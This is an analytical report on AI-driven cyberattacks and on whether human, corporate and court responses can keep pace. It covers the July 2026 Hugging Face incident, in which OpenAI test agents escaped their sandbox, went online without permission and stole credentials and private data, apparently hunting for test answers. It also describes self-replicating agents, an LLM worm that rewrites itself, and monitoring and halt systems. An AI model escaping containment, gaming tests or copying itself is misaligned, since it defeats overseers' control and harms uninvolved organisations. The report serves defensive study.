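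American warnings concern the same kind of software, particularly ARTEX, a free AI tool for testing an organisation's own defences. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), ARTEX came out in July 2026, attackers were misusing it by August, it disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, and the FBI issued its first alert about it on 13 November. A search of records up to 24 November found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, 90 per cent of which had first appeared after the tool left GitHub. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and professional testers, but removing the original copy hadn't stopped people from using the tool.

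About three months passed between the first known misuse and the first FBI alert. In 2001 an FBI-led centre warned of the flaw used by the Code Red worm within a day of a company announcing it, whereas in 2026 someone first had to notice that separate break-ins used the same tool.

On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) extended the warning from ARTEX to AI attack tools in general. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) The FBI described campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world. It named no culprits and announced no arrests (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said the same week that it had responded to "numerous"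 attacks involving automated AI tools.

The FBI advises organisations to contain AI attacks automatically but to require human approval for payments, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). A company can reconnect a machine it disconnected by mistake, but it usually cannot recover money sent to a criminal. The FBI also published 102 internet addresses associated with the attacks, and asked organisations to investigate an address before blocking it, because a cloud provider may since have given it to a harmless customer. An AI system that used such a list to choose machines to disable would eventually disable one belonging to a bystander.

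### Worms that work out their own attacks

People still chose the targets of the attacks in these warnings. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) described a worm that needed no human direction after its release. It used a language model to examine each machine and devise an attack to suit it, rather than repeating one prepared attack. When the worm took over a machine with a powerful enough GPU, it could run its own copy of the model there, and copies of the worm on weaker machines sent their queries to that model.

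The researchers tested the worm on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including servers, workstations and small internet-connected devices. They gave every machine at least one weakness, such as an unpatched flaw, a careless setting or a default password. For its reasoning, the worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on a single GPU. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. Because the worm occasionally rewrote its own code, they checked independently which machines it had taken over instead of relying on its logs.

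On average the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained full control of 23.1 machines and started a working copy of itself on 20.4. Only 44 per cent of its attempts to take control of a machine succeeded. The rest failed mostly because the model wrote faulty code. After a failure, other copies tried the same machine again, and many of them eventually got in.

The worm took about five days to reach half the network, since each target required hundreds of calls to the language model. A rough doubling time follows from the final figure. Growing from one machine to 20.4 takes log₂ 20.4, or about 4.35, doublings, and seven days divided by 4.35 is about 1.6 days. Slammer doubled roughly 16,000 times as fast. The difference matters a great deal to anyone waiting for permission:

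| | Doubling time | Growth during a three-minute approval | Growth during a nine-hour approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | close to saturation | saturation |
| Code Red | 23 minutes | just under 10% | saturation |
| Adaptive worm in the laboratory | about 1.6 days | under 0.1% | about 18% |

The doubling time of 1.6 days is only a rough guide. Guan and colleagues found that infections grew linearly at first, not exponentially, so the worm had no steady doubling time. Counting from the day it reached half the network gives 1.2 days. A network of 33 machines also allows only five doublings, whereas Slammer went through about 16. The laboratory worm soon ran short of easy targets, which would have lasted longer in a large network.

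Other conditions favoured the worm. Every machine was vulnerable and could reach every other, none had defensive software, and a shared pool of GPUs ran the worm's model from the start. In a real company, having to search for weak machines among well-protected ones would slow it, though the researchers expect faster models to speed it up. Even so, the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 100 for this worm to spread as quickly as Code Red.

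A court could therefore rule on a worm like this one before it had spread much further, provided that somebody had noticed it. Carrying out the ruling would be harder, because disabling some of the infected machines does not stop the rest, which can divide the reasoning among the remaining GPUs and reinfect machines that the defenders have cleaned. The slow spread also does not protect machines that are already infected. If the worm's author had wanted to destroy data, each victim could have lost its files as soon as the worm took control.

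A separate experiment produced copies much faster. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May by Palisade Research, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) started one AI agent on a machine in Canada and gave it a single instruction. The agent broke into a machine in the United States and installed a working copy of itself, including the model. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the Finnish copy did the same to one in India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, an average of 54 minutes each, and brought the agent under the laws of four countries.

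If every copy had kept producing another every 54 minutes, their number would have doubled at about half Code Red's speed. But this was a single successful run, in which each target had one easy weakness and no defences, and each machine already held the address of the next. In more than 1,000 other experiments, success was much less reliable. One larger open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, completed the first, second and third steps in 19, 9 and 6 per cent of runs, excluding those in which it refused. At those rates, about one attempt in a thousand would get through all three steps, although someone releasing a real worm could keep trying.

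The success rate on the first step rose from 6 per cent of runs for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later. The Claude models could not copy themselves, because their files stay on Anthropic's computers, so the researchers had them copy an open-weight model instead. Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model that anyone can download and run on one GPU, succeeded in 33 per cent of runs.

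### AI that helps people write a fast worm

An AI model can also help someone write an ordinary worm that then spreads without the model. The slow reasoning takes place before the release, so such a worm could spread as fast as Slammer. Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate this danger in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They consider only worms that damage data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did.

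Halstead and Righetti think the hardest part of making such a worm is obtaining what they call an elite exploit, a program that breaks into widely used software, needs no action by the victim, and gives the attacker extensive control of the machine. The makers of WannaCry and NotPetya had EternalBlue, so they did not have to develop one. Halstead and Righetti put the damage at roughly $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya, and think worse versions of either could have caused about $100 billion.

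In one survey, cybersecurity experts and people with a strong record in forecasting compared a world without further AI progress to one in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months. Their median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 was about three times as high in the second world. Expected damage for the year was two to five times as high, in the tens of billions of dollars. These figures are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best, because only 17 to 21 people answered each round and the questions assumed that developers would release their models openly with no safeguards.

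The survey ended in January 2026, before Anthropic's Claude Mythos model dramatically improved AI's ability to develop exploits. The median expert expected AI to reach the survey's threshold in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late. They do not think the threshold has been met, because Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards when they wrote. But they find it hard to rule out that such a version would meet it.

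They also asked about giving trusted defenders a new model four months before everyone else. The median respondent in each group thought this would reduce the risk, but several doubted that four months would be enough. The history of worms supports that doubt. NotPetya struck three and a half months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, and many companies had still not installed it everywhere.

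### Hutchins's case against "machine speed"

Hutchins calls it marketing when security vendors say, as they often do, that AI lets attackers move at "machine speed" and that only AI can stop them. Attacks have been automated since at least 1988, when the Morris worm infected about a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. Language models are among the slowest ways to automate anything, and WannaCry could have infected hundreds of machines in the time ChatGPT takes to answer a greeting. The breakout times reported by CrowdStrike were also falling steadily before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Hutchins adds that most criminals have little reason to switch to AI while their existing methods work and they can cheaply buy whatever else they need.

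The laboratory results support Hutchins on speed, because a worm that stops to reason about each target took days to do what Slammer did in minutes. The argument from breakout times is weaker. It shows that AI did not start the decline, but attackers' later use of AI could have kept it going. CrowdStrike's figures also end in 2025, before the rise that the NCSC reported.

Hutchins's claim in a September 2026 essay that AI-run attacks were extremely rare has not held up well. The NCSC dates the marked rise in such attacks from that same month, and by December British and US agencies were reporting incidents across several sectors. Hutchins had promised to be the first to raise the alarm if major AI attacks arrived. It is hard to judge whether the autumn's attacks count as major because the FBI has not named any victims.

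The argument also rests on a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Claude Mythos Preview completely took over a simulated company network in only three of ten attempts, even though the network had no active defences. Hutchins calculates that each success cost $8,000 to $42,000 and concludes that a criminal could easily hire people for that. Newer models have overtaken this result. On 1 December, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported that two models had solved the Institute's hardest hacking test, on a network where the testers had planted no flaw. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, the NCSC told all organisations to reassess their risk. It also advised them to install patches within hours. The tests differed, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but it is no longer safe to assume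 that cost and unreliability will keep criminals away from AI.

Hutchins's practical advice has held up better. He thinks some defensive steps should happen without waiting for a person's approval. Alerts for password theft are rarely false, so when software detects it, a simple rule that needs no AI should immediately isolate the machine and lock the account. A person can undo a mistaken lockout in minutes, but nobody can reverse the encryption of a whole network. The FBI's advice on automatic containment is similar. Under both, people choose the response before the attack, as network operators could have done before Slammer.

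The NCSC has set out a plan for AI agents that find and contain intruders at machine speed, according to Futurescot. But David Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, has warned that such systems are not yet mature enough to rely on. According to Hutchins, defence may be the harder job for an AI agent because the attacker's agent can usually tell whether a step has worked, while the defender's has to search many alerts for the intruder, work out what the intruder has taken and avoid shutting down something the business needs.

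Hutchins thinks prevention beats faster reaction, because an attacker's speed doesn't matter if the passwords are out of reach. Prevention is harder against an adaptive worm. A single patch fully protects a machine against a worm that can exploit only one flaw, but the worm built by Guan and colleagues would look for another way in. It could also exploit flaws disclosed after its language model was trained. The researchers gave it published information about several flaws from April and May 2026, and it took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Defenders can no longer count on having months between the announcement of a flaw and a worm that exploits it.

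Besides patching, Hutchins's essay recommends preventing most machines on a network from connecting to one another and giving each account only the access it needs. These measures work against many attacks, including ones nobody has invented yet. Guan and colleagues recommend much the same, and describe their test network, in which every machine could reach every other, as the worst case. They did not run the worm on a divided network, so their results don't show how many days such barriers would delay it.

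## OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face, July 2026

The adaptive worm and Palisade's agents attacked machines that researchers had set up for the purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for the public to share. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents got out of the test environment and onto the internet. OpenAI (2026) concluded that they had gone to Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

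Both companies have published detailed records, so it is possible to set the agents' actions beside the defenders' almost hour by hour.

### The agents' timeline and the defenders'

skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's count of about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. That is about 160 an hour, or one every 22 seconds. The pace varied a good deal. The daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* run from 1,130 on the last day to 7,677 on Saturday 11 July, when the agents acted every 11 seconds on average.

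The agents were much slower than Slammer, and a person could type commands at their speed for a while, though not for four and a half days. Most of their actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The agents kept trying other routes when one failed.

Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. All times are UTC.

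| Date | OpenAI's agents | People at the two companies |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | reach the internet without permission | an OpenAI team notices at about this time |
| 26–27 June | take administrator control of an internal OpenAI service | OpenAI's on-call staff investigate an alert and let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | overload the same service, which fails | OpenAI opens a security incident, rebuilds the service and resumes testing |
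| 8–10 July | get back onto the internet and find 14 Hugging Face users' credentials | no known response |
| 11 July | obtain Hugging Face's internal credentials at 04:38 and run commands on its servers from 16:07 | no known response |
| 12 July | gain control of several groups of servers and copy private data | no known response |
| 13 July | copy private source code; last recovered action at 14:14 | Hugging Face detects and removes the agents, probably on this day |
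| 14–18 July | continue to target OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion on the 16th; OpenAI contacts it as a customer on the 17th |
| 19 July | take over an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI receives an alert at 12:03 and begins stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | the two companies establish that they are investigating the same agents |
| 21 July | | OpenAI tells the public |

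### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had several opportunities to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and going online without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the internal service had failed, responders found that an intruder had taken control of it. They rebuilt it and blocked the route they knew about. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet by 00:06 on 8 July.

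These warnings left plenty of time to respond. The agents first obtained Hugging Face's internal credentials on 11 July, about 45 days after the late-May observation, two weeks after the on-call staff's decision, and five days and nine hours after OpenAI opened the July incident.

Late May may be too early a starting point. OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" model, apparently the one that did most of the damage, on 11 June, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a chronology based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. Nobody could have halted that model in May, although OpenAI could have closed the channels that its agents later used. The alert of 27 June is a fairer starting point because it concerned the same test and agents running on the same model. The harm came two weeks after that alert. OpenAI began stopping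 the tests at their source 22 days after the alert, about eight days too late to prevent the harm.

OpenAI owned the computers and the models, so it needed no warrant, and it already had at least some of the relevant information. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the agents' message board or why it mattered, which was a failure of reporting. In June, by contrast, the staff with the authority to stop the run looked at the evidence and decided not to stop it. The evidence may not have seemed alarming because a test of hacking ability produces alerts that look like hacking.

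The June decision was probably quick, but it was wrong, so it does not fit the usual complaint that human institutions are too slow. Comparing the response time with the time to harm shows whether permission would arrive soon enough, but it assumes that somebody eventually gives it. Wiener's warning is closer to what happened, because the people at OpenAI could turn the machine off but didn't know that they needed to.

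Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* presents the episode as a series of missed signals, and OpenAI accepts that some could have led to an earlier response. Hugging Face may have had an early sign too. The News International's *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026) describes agents using two accounts on the platform to send oddly structured files to Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI has separately described its agents' activity on Hugging Face on 26 May, but found no evidence connecting it to the July intrusion.

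### Hugging Face removes the agents

At 04:35 on Saturday 11 July, an agent uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face. Three minutes later it had credentials for the company's internal systems. No human could have responded in time to prevent that first theft, but the agents took another eleven and a half hours to run their first command on one of the servers. By 17:58 they had confirmed that they could run commands on several. This was slow compared with criminal intruders, who take an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first machine they compromise.

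Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on Thursday 16 July and wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which presumably means Monday the 13th at the earliest. If Hugging Face's countermeasures are why the recovered actions end at 14:14 that Monday, the company expelled the agents within about 14 hours of detecting them. The agents had already operated undetected over the weekend, so detection was probably the longest step.

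To contain the intrusion, Hugging Face fixed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. The company was protecting its own systems, so it could start without asking a judge or knowing who the intruder was.

Hugging Face responded too late to stop the agents from copying its private data and source code, and it could not recall those copies. It found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public. The agents were after information, and Adrien Carreira, who worked on the company's technical report, told Forlini that the agents had marked every destructive command to its cloud systems as a trial run, which simulates the action without carrying it out. Hugging Face could therefore undo much of the damage by rebuilding machines and changing passwords.

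A hostile agent with the same access could have done much worse. OpenAI found that its agents went from their first command on a single server to administrator-level control across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They had that control by about 05:00 on 12 July, roughly a day after the malicious upload, and their last recovered action came 33 hours later. If the agents had used that control to wipe the servers, Hugging Face's response would have come more than a day too late, and no change in the law on warrants would have helped.

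Hugging Face did meet one refusal, from the safety filters on commercial AI models. Its staff tried to use these models over the internet to analyse the log of more than 17,000 events, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because a log full of real attack commands looks the same whether an attacker or a victim submits it. According to Forlini, the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, ran it on its own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that it says would normally take days. The company has not said how much time it lost, but it now advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

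### A week to find the source

Expelling the agents protected Hugging Face, but the agents kept running. They had been working through other companies' services and a series of short-lived machines, and they could have chosen another target. Stopping them at the source meant halting the tests at OpenAI, which required someone to know that the agents came from there.

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it did not know which language model had powered the agents. It thought the attacker might have used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or an open-weight model with none. OpenAI read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data. Neither company knew yet that the agents were OpenAI's.

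OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned unusual activity on its own network, and responders at first saw no connection to Hugging Face. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them during its own response. In its investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account the agents had used for storage.

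Attribution, or establishing who is behind an attack, therefore took about a week from the agents' removal but only about a day from OpenAI's alert. The evidence was quick to interpret once somebody combined its two halves. Hugging Face had one half in its logs, possibly for several days, but it isn't clear when its investigators first saw the server's name or understood what it meant.

A week was still quick compared with the five months governments took to name a culprit for WannaCry. OpenAI also helped by telephoning Hugging Face, sharing what it knew and announcing its own responsibility the next day. A criminal group or a foreign intelligence service would have done none of that, and Hugging Face might still be looking for the source.

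The delay did do harm, mostly to OpenAI. Between 13 and 19 July, its agents turned back to the company's own systems. On the 19th alone, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI's responders stopped the first tests five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. Three minutes earlier, an agent had solved the task OpenAI originally set it.

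### What the police or a court could have done on 13 July

Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it had reported the intrusion to "law enforcement agencies", but did not name them or say when. Combs (2026) reported on 23 July, in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, that the FBI had declined to comment. On 29 July, Forlini still could not establish whether or when Hugging Face had told the FBI. OpenAI's list of key events, which runs until 20 July, includes no contact with any authority.

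The public record therefore does not show what, if anything, the FBI or any other police force did in July. It contains no warrant, seizure or court order from the days when the agents were active. The first dated use of legal power seems to be a subpoena that Alabama's attorney general sent to OpenAI in the last week of August, about six weeks after the agents' last recovered action at Hugging Face. Axios reported that other states' attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents. Subpoenas and preservation requests help establish what happened and who should be held responsible.

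Even if Hugging Face had called the FBI at the moment of detection on 13 July, and a judge had been waiting to approve whatever the FBI asked for, the FBI would still have had to decide what to write in its application. That would have been harder than getting approval, since a judge can read an urgent application in minutes.

A warrant must describe a place to search or a thing to seize, but it does not have to name a culprit. Investigators could have described several such places or things. The agents had worked partly from a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the public without a password, and they had used other people's accounts on several services. In the United States, investigators can require such companies to preserve their records while a court considers a warrant for them. The records would have helped to identify the agents and might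 have led to OpenAI before the 20th, but they would not have stopped the agents.

The court might also have ordered Modal to shut down the customer's program, though Modal could have done that without an order because the program ran on its computers. The shutdown would have removed one of the agents' bases, but an innocent customer would have lost some work. The agents had other routes, and their behavior over the previous four days suggests they would have looked for more.

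A court order telling OpenAI to halt its tests would have worked, but on 13 July nobody knew to ask for one. If investigators had recognised the OpenAI server's name in Hugging Face's logs, they could have telephoned the company, which had good reason to stop the tests itself. They would have needed a court order only if OpenAI had refused.

An AI system authorized to strike back on its own would have failed because of the same gap in knowledge. On 13 July it could have found the Modal customer's program and the borrowed accounts, but disabling them, even within a second, would have harmed bystanders and left the agents running at OpenAI.

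Arresting someone would have been harder still, because nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Samuel traced a machine's apparent intentions to its programmers, but OpenAI's programmers had asked the agents to solve a test and had tried to keep them off the internet. A subpoena in August can help to establish whether that makes the company negligent.

### A halt within 35 seconds

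Both companies have since tried to shorten their response times. Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one pages a responder within minutes "any day of the week". The wording suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay in noticing the agents. The change addresses detection and reporting, probably the company's slowest steps.

OpenAI changed how it decides whether to pause activity that its monitoring system flags. Under the rules in its August report, the system should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying behaviour, and the most serious alerts page somebody at any hour. If the people paged cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, responders confirmed that the agents were misusing an internal service but let them continue. Under the new rules, a confirmed alert that serious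 should lead to a pause.

OpenAI also states that its current monitoring, which examines the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it is a weak test of how the system would handle something new, because OpenAI had studied this incident closely and used it to improve how well such monitors recognise the same behaviour.

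The fastest new safeguard is a system that can halt models across OpenAI's research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a model stops producing output within 35 seconds of a decision to pause or stop its job. At their average pace in July, the agents would have taken one or two more actions in that time. The models also stop if the system itself fails. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's wider safeguards, including isolated test environments and the disclosure of incidents.

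The 35 seconds begin only when somebody has decided to intervene, so the figure covers acting and leaves out the rest. If OpenAI meets all its targets, a serious alert could still take just over an hour to end in a halt:

| Step | OpenAI's target | Actions at the agents' average pace in July |
|---|---|---|
| Notifying staff once monitoring finds the behaviour | 30 minutes | about 80 |
| Deciding whether the alert is false | 30 minutes | about 80 |
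| Halting the model | 35 seconds | 1 or 2 |

A response that took an hour would have come too late to prevent the first theft of credentials on 11 July, which took three minutes, but soon enough to stop the agents before they ran any commands on Hugging Face's servers that afternoon.

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and that a job stops automatically, with no human decision, if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. OpenAI can accept false alarms because they interrupt only its own research, and staff can restart the job afterwards.

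The halt system works only on computers that OpenAI controls. If an agent had copied itself onto machines elsewhere, as the agents in Palisade's experiment did, halting the original would have left the copies running.

Stopping an attack also depends on somebody noticing it. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had broken into real systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had the authority to stop that test at any moment, but it didn't find the intrusion until about three months later, when the attack was already over. Meta has also said that one of its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's agents within days of their break-in, and the agents then set off an alarm on OpenAI's own network.

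## The FBI's 2021 warrant to clean hacked mail servers, and how long courts take

The public record of the Hugging Face intrusion contains no warrant, so it offers little evidence about how long a court would have taken. In April 2021 the FBI got a warrant to enter hundreds of other people's mail servers and delete scripts that hackers had hidden there. The court unsealed most of the application that month, and the dates in it limit how much of the delay the judge could have caused.

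### Six weeks from disclosure to clean-up

In early January 2021, hackers began breaking into servers that ran Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email system, through flaws that had no patch. Microsoft named the first group HAFNIUM and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. At first the group chose a narrow set of American targets, including law firms, defence contractors and researchers on infectious disease. In late February, while Microsoft was preparing its patch, the hackers began breaking into as many servers as they could find and left a web shell on each, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Takes Novel Action to Remove State-Sponsored Hacking Group’s Malicious Code* (2021). A web shell is a hidden script that lets someone control a server over the internet, and it keeps working after the owner installs the patch.

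| Date in 2021 | Event | Days since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Early January | HAFNIUM's first known break-ins | – |
| Late February | HAFNIUM installs web shells on a huge scale | – |
| 2 March | Microsoft discloses the flaws | 0 |
| 10 March | The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency publish a joint advisory | 8 |
| 31 March | A scan finds hundreds of web shells still in place | 29 |
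| 9 April | The FBI begins deleting them | 38 |
| 13 April | The FBI has finished, and the Justice Department announces the operation | 42 |

The disclosure temporarily made matters worse, because other groups rushed to break into servers whose owners had not yet installed the patch. The FBI agent who applied for the warrant cited reports that hackers had compromised at least 60,000 Microsoft customers worldwide, and one researcher's suspicion that they had automated the attacks.

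For most of March, officials left the clean-up to the servers' owners. Microsoft and other companies released tools for finding the web shells, and owners removed thousands of them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* (2021). The remaining shells belonged to one early hacking group, which had given each a unique name and location. The agent doubted that the owners of the servers still infected would find the shells or know how to remove them.

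The judge caused at most a small part of the delay. The agent cites the scan of 31 March in the application, attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents and [Proposed] Order* (2021), so the FBI cannot have finished writing it before then. The FBI asked to begin on 9 April. The judge therefore had the papers for at most nine of the 38 days, and probably for much less.

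Most of the delay in deciding came before any judge was involved, while officials gave owners time to clean their own servers. Removing the judge might have brought the FBI's clean-up forward by a few days, which would have mattered only if someone used a web shell to do new damage in those days. It would not have protected the email that HAFNIUM copied in January and February, before the public knew of the flaws. The FBI could have saved more time by applying for a warrant on 10 March instead of publishing advice and waiting. It might then have finished about three weeks earlier, but it would have entered many servers that their owners were about to clean themselves.

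### What Rule 41(b)(6)(B) permits

A federal magistrate judge can normally approve searches only within the judge's own district, and the United States has 94 districts. Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, in force since December 2016, makes an exception for some hacking cases. It lets a judge in any district where activities related to the crime may have occurred approve a remote search of computers in other districts too. Three conditions apply:

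- The investigation concerns a violation of the part of federal law that covers damaging computers.
- Someone has damaged the computers in question without authorisation.
- The computers are in five or more districts.

The rule's drafters had botnets in mind, according to an FBI affidavit on the U.S. Department of Justice website. A botnet is a network of hacked machines that one group controls, and the machines may be anywhere. In the Exchange case, the agent listed eight districts, from Massachusetts to Idaho, as examples. Without the rule, the FBI would presumably have needed a separate warrant in each district. The rule saves time during an emergency because it settled the question of jurisdiction in advance.

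The rule permits searching, seizing and copying, and does not mention repairs. The FBI justified the clean-up under the rule by treating each web shell as evidence of the crime and a tool used to commit it, which agents could copy and then delete. Federal law defines damage broadly enough that the presence of a web shell counted as damage. The warrant forbade the FBI to copy or change anything else, so it did not patch the servers or remove other malicious software. Morrison Foerster still thought the operation was novel, because earlier ones had mostly seized the hackers' own control servers and left the victims' machines alone.

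The FBI first tested its delete command on its own server, to check that nothing else would change, and briefed an outside expert on the code. It did not tell the owners in advance because it feared the hackers would learn of the plan and alter the web shells. It asked the court to let it delay notice for up to 30 days. Owners had no chance to object beforehand, so the judge was the only outsider who could refuse the warrant.

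### A warrant that covers machines not yet found

The Exchange warrant identified each web shell by its exact address, and nobody could compile such a list for a worm that infects new machines every minute. A later operation against a program called PlugX avoided this problem.

Hackers use PlugX to control other people's Windows computers and steal files. The version in this case spreads on USB sticks. Mustang Panda, a group that the FBI believes the Chinese government pays for its work, had used PlugX since at least 2014. In September 2023 Sekoia, a French security company, found the server from which the group controlled this version, and by July 2024 French police had taken it over, Courthouse News reported. Infected computers kept contacting the server for instructions, so the police could now reply with PlugX's built-in command to delete itself.

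The FBI obtained its first warrant to use that command on American computers on 28 August 2024. Judges issued nine warrants, each lasting 14 days. The last expired on 3 January 2025, and by then the operation had cleaned about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* shows that the warrants covered any computer in the United States that was infected with a specific version of PlugX, contacted a specific server, and responded to a request for its internet address. Because the warrants did not list individual machines, the FBI could have a computer cleaned as soon as it met these conditions, without going back to the judge.

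A warrant is therefore much more useful against a fast threat than its reputation suggests, because a judge can approve a rule for choosing targets and software can then apply it at machine speed for two weeks. But the PlugX operation depended on knowing the malware thoroughly and controlling its only command server. The laboratory worm that Guan and colleagues built had no such server, and it sometimes rewrote its own code. A warrant could still describe the infected machines, but the FBI would have no tested command to send them.

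Two operations announced in 2026 were also directed at hackers who had been active for a long time:

| Operation | Hackers active since | Dates of the operation | What the FBI or its partners cleaned in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange web shells | January 2021 | 9–13 April 2021 | web shells on hundreds of servers |
| PlugX | 2014 or earlier | 28 August 2024 to 3 January 2025 | about 4,258 computers and networks |
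| Masquerade | 2024 or earlier | announced 7 April 2026 | hijacked home and office routers |
| Gootloader | 2018 | announced 12 November 2026 | part of a total of over 100 servers |

In Operation Masquerade, the FBI reset routers that Russian military intelligence had reconfigured to divert users' traffic and steal passwords. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network* says any owner can undo the FBI's changes by pressing the router's reset button. This is useful in a forcible defence because it limits the harm a mistake does to the owner. Gootloader, a program that gives ransomware gangs access to computers, had infected at least 25,000 machines worldwide and contributed to about $28.8 million of losses among at least 44 American victims before the clean-up, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware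 Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026).

Neither announcement gives the date of the warrant, so we don't know how long the judges took. A few days in court would hardly have mattered against hackers who had been at work for more than a year. But these cases don't represent cyberattacks in general, because the FBI chooses operations that it has time to prepare. Nobody would have applied for a warrant to stop the Slammer worm, because its infections doubled every 8.5 seconds.

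### Three minutes with a judge

The best measurements of how quickly judges decide warrant applications come from ordinary police work in Utah. The state's electronic system records, to the second, when an officer submits an application, when a judge first opens it, and when the judge rules on it. *Unwarranted Warrants* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analysed 33,465 applications from March 2017 to January 2020. Judges eventually approved 98 per cent of them, and more than 93 per cent on the first attempt.

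| Outcome | Applications | Fastest tenth took at most | Median | Mean, without extreme cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 57 s | 2 min 50 s | 6 min 47 s |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2 min 33 s | 6 min 54 s | 20 min 51 s |
| Withdrawn | 1,453 | 30 s | 6 min 32 s | 38 min 4 s |
| All | 33,465 | 57 s | 3 min 3 s | 9 min 3 s |

These figures cover the time from when the judge opens the application to the decision. They exclude the time the officer spent writing it, any review by a prosecutor, the wait until the judge checked the queue, and the search itself. A judge may be asleep or in a hearing when the text message arrives. The figures can also overstate the time spent reading, because they include any phone calls the judge takes while the file is open.

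Many of the applications were simple. Requests to test a suspected drunk driver's blood were among the most common, and some differed only in the names, date and place. An application to enter hundreds of strangers' servers would surely take longer to read and far longer to write. The three-minute approval assumed earlier for Code Red and Slammer is therefore close to the best case.

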